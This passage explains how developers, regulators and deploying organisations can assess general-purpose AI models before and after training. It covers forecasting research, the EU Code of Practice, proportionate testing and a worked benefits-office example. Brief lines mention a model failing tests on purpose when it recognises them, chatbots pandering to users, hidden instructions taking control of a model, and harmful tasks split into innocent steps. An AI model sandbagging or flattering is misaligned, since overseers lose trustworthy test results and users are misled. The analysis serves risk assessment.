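The benefits office's fraud model had one task, so the office could question it before anyone built it. A general-purpose model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, can perform a wide variety of tasks, and its developer starts training it before anyone has chosen most of them. The same model may later draft benefit letters, write software and tutor children. There is therefore no single target variable to check beforehand and no single group of affected people to consult.

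The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls for developers to assess general-purpose models "from the earliest design stages", but acknowledges that the range of uses makes this hard, and that fairly simple changes can improve a model's abilities after training. The same flaw can be serious in one use and harmless in another. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) gives the example of made-up facts, which matter a great deal in a summary of search results but perhaps not at all in a brainstorm for a story. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists an incomplete description of a model's use as a risk in itself.

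Somebody still formulates a problem, but the work is split between different people at three different moments:

| Moment | Who decides | What they can know | What they can assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to train | The developer's executives | The planned data and computing power, and how earlier models turned out | Which dangerous abilities might appear, whether safeguards will be ready, and whether to train at all |
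| The written specification | The developer's research and policy staff | How they want the model to behave, and where instructions are likely to conflict | Whether these are the right rules, by working through cases on paper |
| The choice of a use | The organisation that puts the model to work | The task, the people it affects, and how the finished model behaves | The same things as for a system built for one purpose |

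An organisation choosing a use for a general-purpose model is in much the same position as the benefits office in January, except that it can try the model straight away. Criminal uses are different because no responsible organisation chooses them. If a criminal might use a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer has to consider that risk when it decides whether to train and release the model, because the hospital may never have heard of it.

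### Assessing a model before training it

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 of 303 invited experts rated 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks. One of the 27 was a "pre-development risk assessment", in which a developer forecasts a model's abilities before training it and uses the forecast to decide what to do.

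The survey's list of eight priorities included assessment before deployment but not assessment before development. Between 70% and 86% of experts agreed that assessment before deployment would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. No more than 7% thought assessment before development was technically impossible. But only 24 experts commented on the feasibility of any measure, and some of them doubted that anyone could forecast a model's abilities, or the specific harms that would follow, before training.

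The survey is weak evidence about how well such assessments would work. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Only about six respondents worked in industry, where developers make these forecasts. Experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, so an expert who left one out did not necessarily oppose it.

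#### What researchers have learned about forecasting since

Before training a model, a developer chooses how much computing power to use, so a forecast based on computing power can inform the decision to train. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from thousands of models to estimate, for each amount of computing power, a score that 98% of models would not exceed. They checked these estimates against models from the following quarter. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the estimated score was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, new models exceeded the estimated score more often than predicted.

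This is progress, but it has large limits. Zhang and colleagues tested the forecasts only within the range of computing power that earlier models had used, so the results are little guide to how well the method would work for a much larger model, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They also note that a new training method could raise the scores achievable with a given amount of computing power. Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not be an estimate of risk.

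Other forecasts start from smaller or unfinished models. Developers often track how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but this is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found indicators that forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computing power with about half the error of existing methods. They also used the indicators to rank 25 possible sets of training data with roughly a ten-thousandth of the computing power that direct testing would take, so a developer could use them before a large training run.

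Some warning signs appear only during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in small public models, a measurable internal change came before the ability to continue a repeated sequence. In one case the change was visible after 1 billion tokens (pieces of text) and the ability after 21 billion. Copying a sequence is a very simple skill, and it is unclear whether dangerous abilities have similar precursors.

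Asking an AI model for a forecast does not yet solve the problem. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could predict changes in scores later in a run. Overall, neither did better than simply assuming the latest score would stay the same. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context increased its error by 27%.

The doubts in the 2024 survey therefore still apply to specific harms, but a developer may not need a precise forecast. Suppose training takes four months, and preparing safeguards against a dangerous ability takes six months and costs $5 million. If the developer starts on the safeguards only after training, and they turn out to be necessary, the six-month delay costs $50 million. Starting two months before training avoids the delay, but wastes $5 million if the ability never appears. Starting early is worthwhile if the ability has more than about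 a 9% chance of appearing.

### Deciding how the model should behave

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus report distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks that a system does what its specification describes. Validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. Validation is the closest equivalent to reviewing a problem formulation.

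Suppose a benefits office instructs an assistant to discuss only the office's own payments, and a claimant tells it there is no food in the house. The developer has to decide in the specification whether the office's instruction or the claimant's need matters more, and so whether the assistant should mention a food bank. The developer can discuss this with claimants and benefits staff before training anything. Later tests can check whether the finished model follows the rule, but a model could pass them even if the rule is bad.

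The Singapore participants consider validation fundamentally difficult. A chatbot trained to say things users approve of may pander to their opinions. Some laboratory instructions are useful for both medicine and weapons, and a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. People also disagree about how AI should behave. Voting and similar procedures can help balance their views, but the participants warn that these procedures can distract from deeper problems of bias and power.

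For harms that have not happened yet, the participants recommend structured methods from safety engineering, which AI developers do not yet use widely. A developer can put the results into a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe, with its assumptions stated. This is one way to act despite the evidence dilemma. But the participants were agreeing on what to research, so their report is better evidence of research gaps than of which methods work.

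### What the EU code requires

The EU has turned parts of this into commitments. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one of them.

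An unofficial copy of the text, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out these commitments:

| Stage | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Planning, which can begin before training | Estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, and describe the safeguards each tier would need |
| During development | Run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing, and continue only if the risks are acceptable |
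| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment, and report the model's specification, its expected uses and any assumptions about how others will build on it |

A developer can do part of the risk analysis without a model. The code suggests studying past incidents, forecasting trends, and interviewing experts and members of the public, including vulnerable groups.

The commitment about acceptable risk is the strongest one for early assessment. If a developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures to keep them acceptable before it continues. On a plain reading, this could delay a training run. But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

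The first draft of the code would have made developers notify the EU two weeks before training an advanced model, according to the news site The Decoder. The final text sets later deadlines, requiring a developer to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code's full risk process applies to major deployment decisions, though it considers the chapter far stricter than current industry practice. Developers can choose to start earlier, and the template that the evaluation group METR wrote for safety frameworks has a separate step for planning development.

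#### How much testing is proportionate

Tests at every stage could become very expensive, and EU law requires regulators to act proportionately. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply this principle to tests of advanced models. Several of them work for the European Commission, but they wrote in a personal capacity. They propose three criteria:

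- **Suitable.** The test provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in ability, relate to a specific risk and follow sound measurement practice.
- **Necessary.** No other test is at least as effective and less of a burden.
- **Balanced.** The burden is not clearly out of proportion to what the test can reveal.

They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones if the results are unclear or worrying. One of their examples, HonestCyberEval, shows a model the section of code that contains a planted security flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. CyberGym is more realistic but appears to cost more.

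Suppose a developer wants to test 20 versions of a model during training, and a simple test costs $5,000 while a realistic one costs $200,000. If four versions do well enough on the simple test to need the realistic one, the total is $900,000, compared with $4 million for giving all 20 the realistic test. Skipping the realistic test for the other 16 is justified only if their failures are genuine, and a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose.

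Before training, there is no model to test. If nobody has yet estimated the risk, Mougan and colleagues would base the choice of tests on early indicators such as the training data, the development methods and the expected number of users. They acknowledge that there is no established method for weighing a test's burden against its value, so regulators will still have to use judgement.

### An assistant for the benefits office

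Suppose the benefits office buys access to a general-purpose model and builds an assistant that answers applicants' questions about the form. The goal is the one in its problem statement, to reduce the 600 mistakes a year that applicants make about income and household. The developer and the office can each assess different risks:

| Risk | What the developer can assess | What only the office can assess |
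|---|---|---|
| False answers | How often the model makes things up on general tests | How often it misstates this office's rules, and what that costs a household |
| Poor service in some languages | How well the model handles each language | Which languages applicants speak, and whether they understand the answers |
| Manipulation by outsiders | How easily hidden instructions can take control of the model | Which records the assistant can open, and what it can change |
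| Criminal misuse | Whether the model can help someone to plan a cyberattack | Little beyond its own systems |
| The wrong project | Nothing, since it doesn't know about the project | Whether a clearer form would prevent more mistakes |

The developer's results are a useful starting point. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories to the EU code also commit to giving documentation to organisations that build systems on their models, except for some open-source models. But the developer could not have consulted this office's applicants before training, or tested the model on rules the developer had never seen.

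Say the developer reports that 2% of the model's answers to general questions are wrong. The office tries the assistant on 400 questions from past applicants:

| Subject | Questions tested | Wrong answers | Expected questions a year | Expected wrong answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, deadlines and how to apply | 300 | 3 (1%) | 6,000 | 60 |
| Income and household | 100 | 21 (21%) | 2,000 | 420 |

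The assistant does worst on the subject it was meant to help with. If half of those 420 wrong answers each led to an underpayment of $600, households would lose $126,000 a year. Sending all 2,000 questions to staff would cost $30,000, at $15 a call. Only 100 questions were tested, so the true error rate could be as low as 14%, but even then households would lose about $84,000. The office should therefore let the assistant handle the simple questions and send the rest to staff, unless a better model or clearer source documents bring the error rate down.

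The office should keep the 400 questions and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. It also has to watch for changes it makes itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that new tools or instructions can alter a deployed system, so evaluation has to follow the actual use. If a caseworker starts asking the assistant whether an applicant seems honest, the office is using it as a fraud detector, though nobody proposed, bought or assessed one. Managers would have no new model or contract to alert them to this change, so the conditions of the approval should include the permitted uses.
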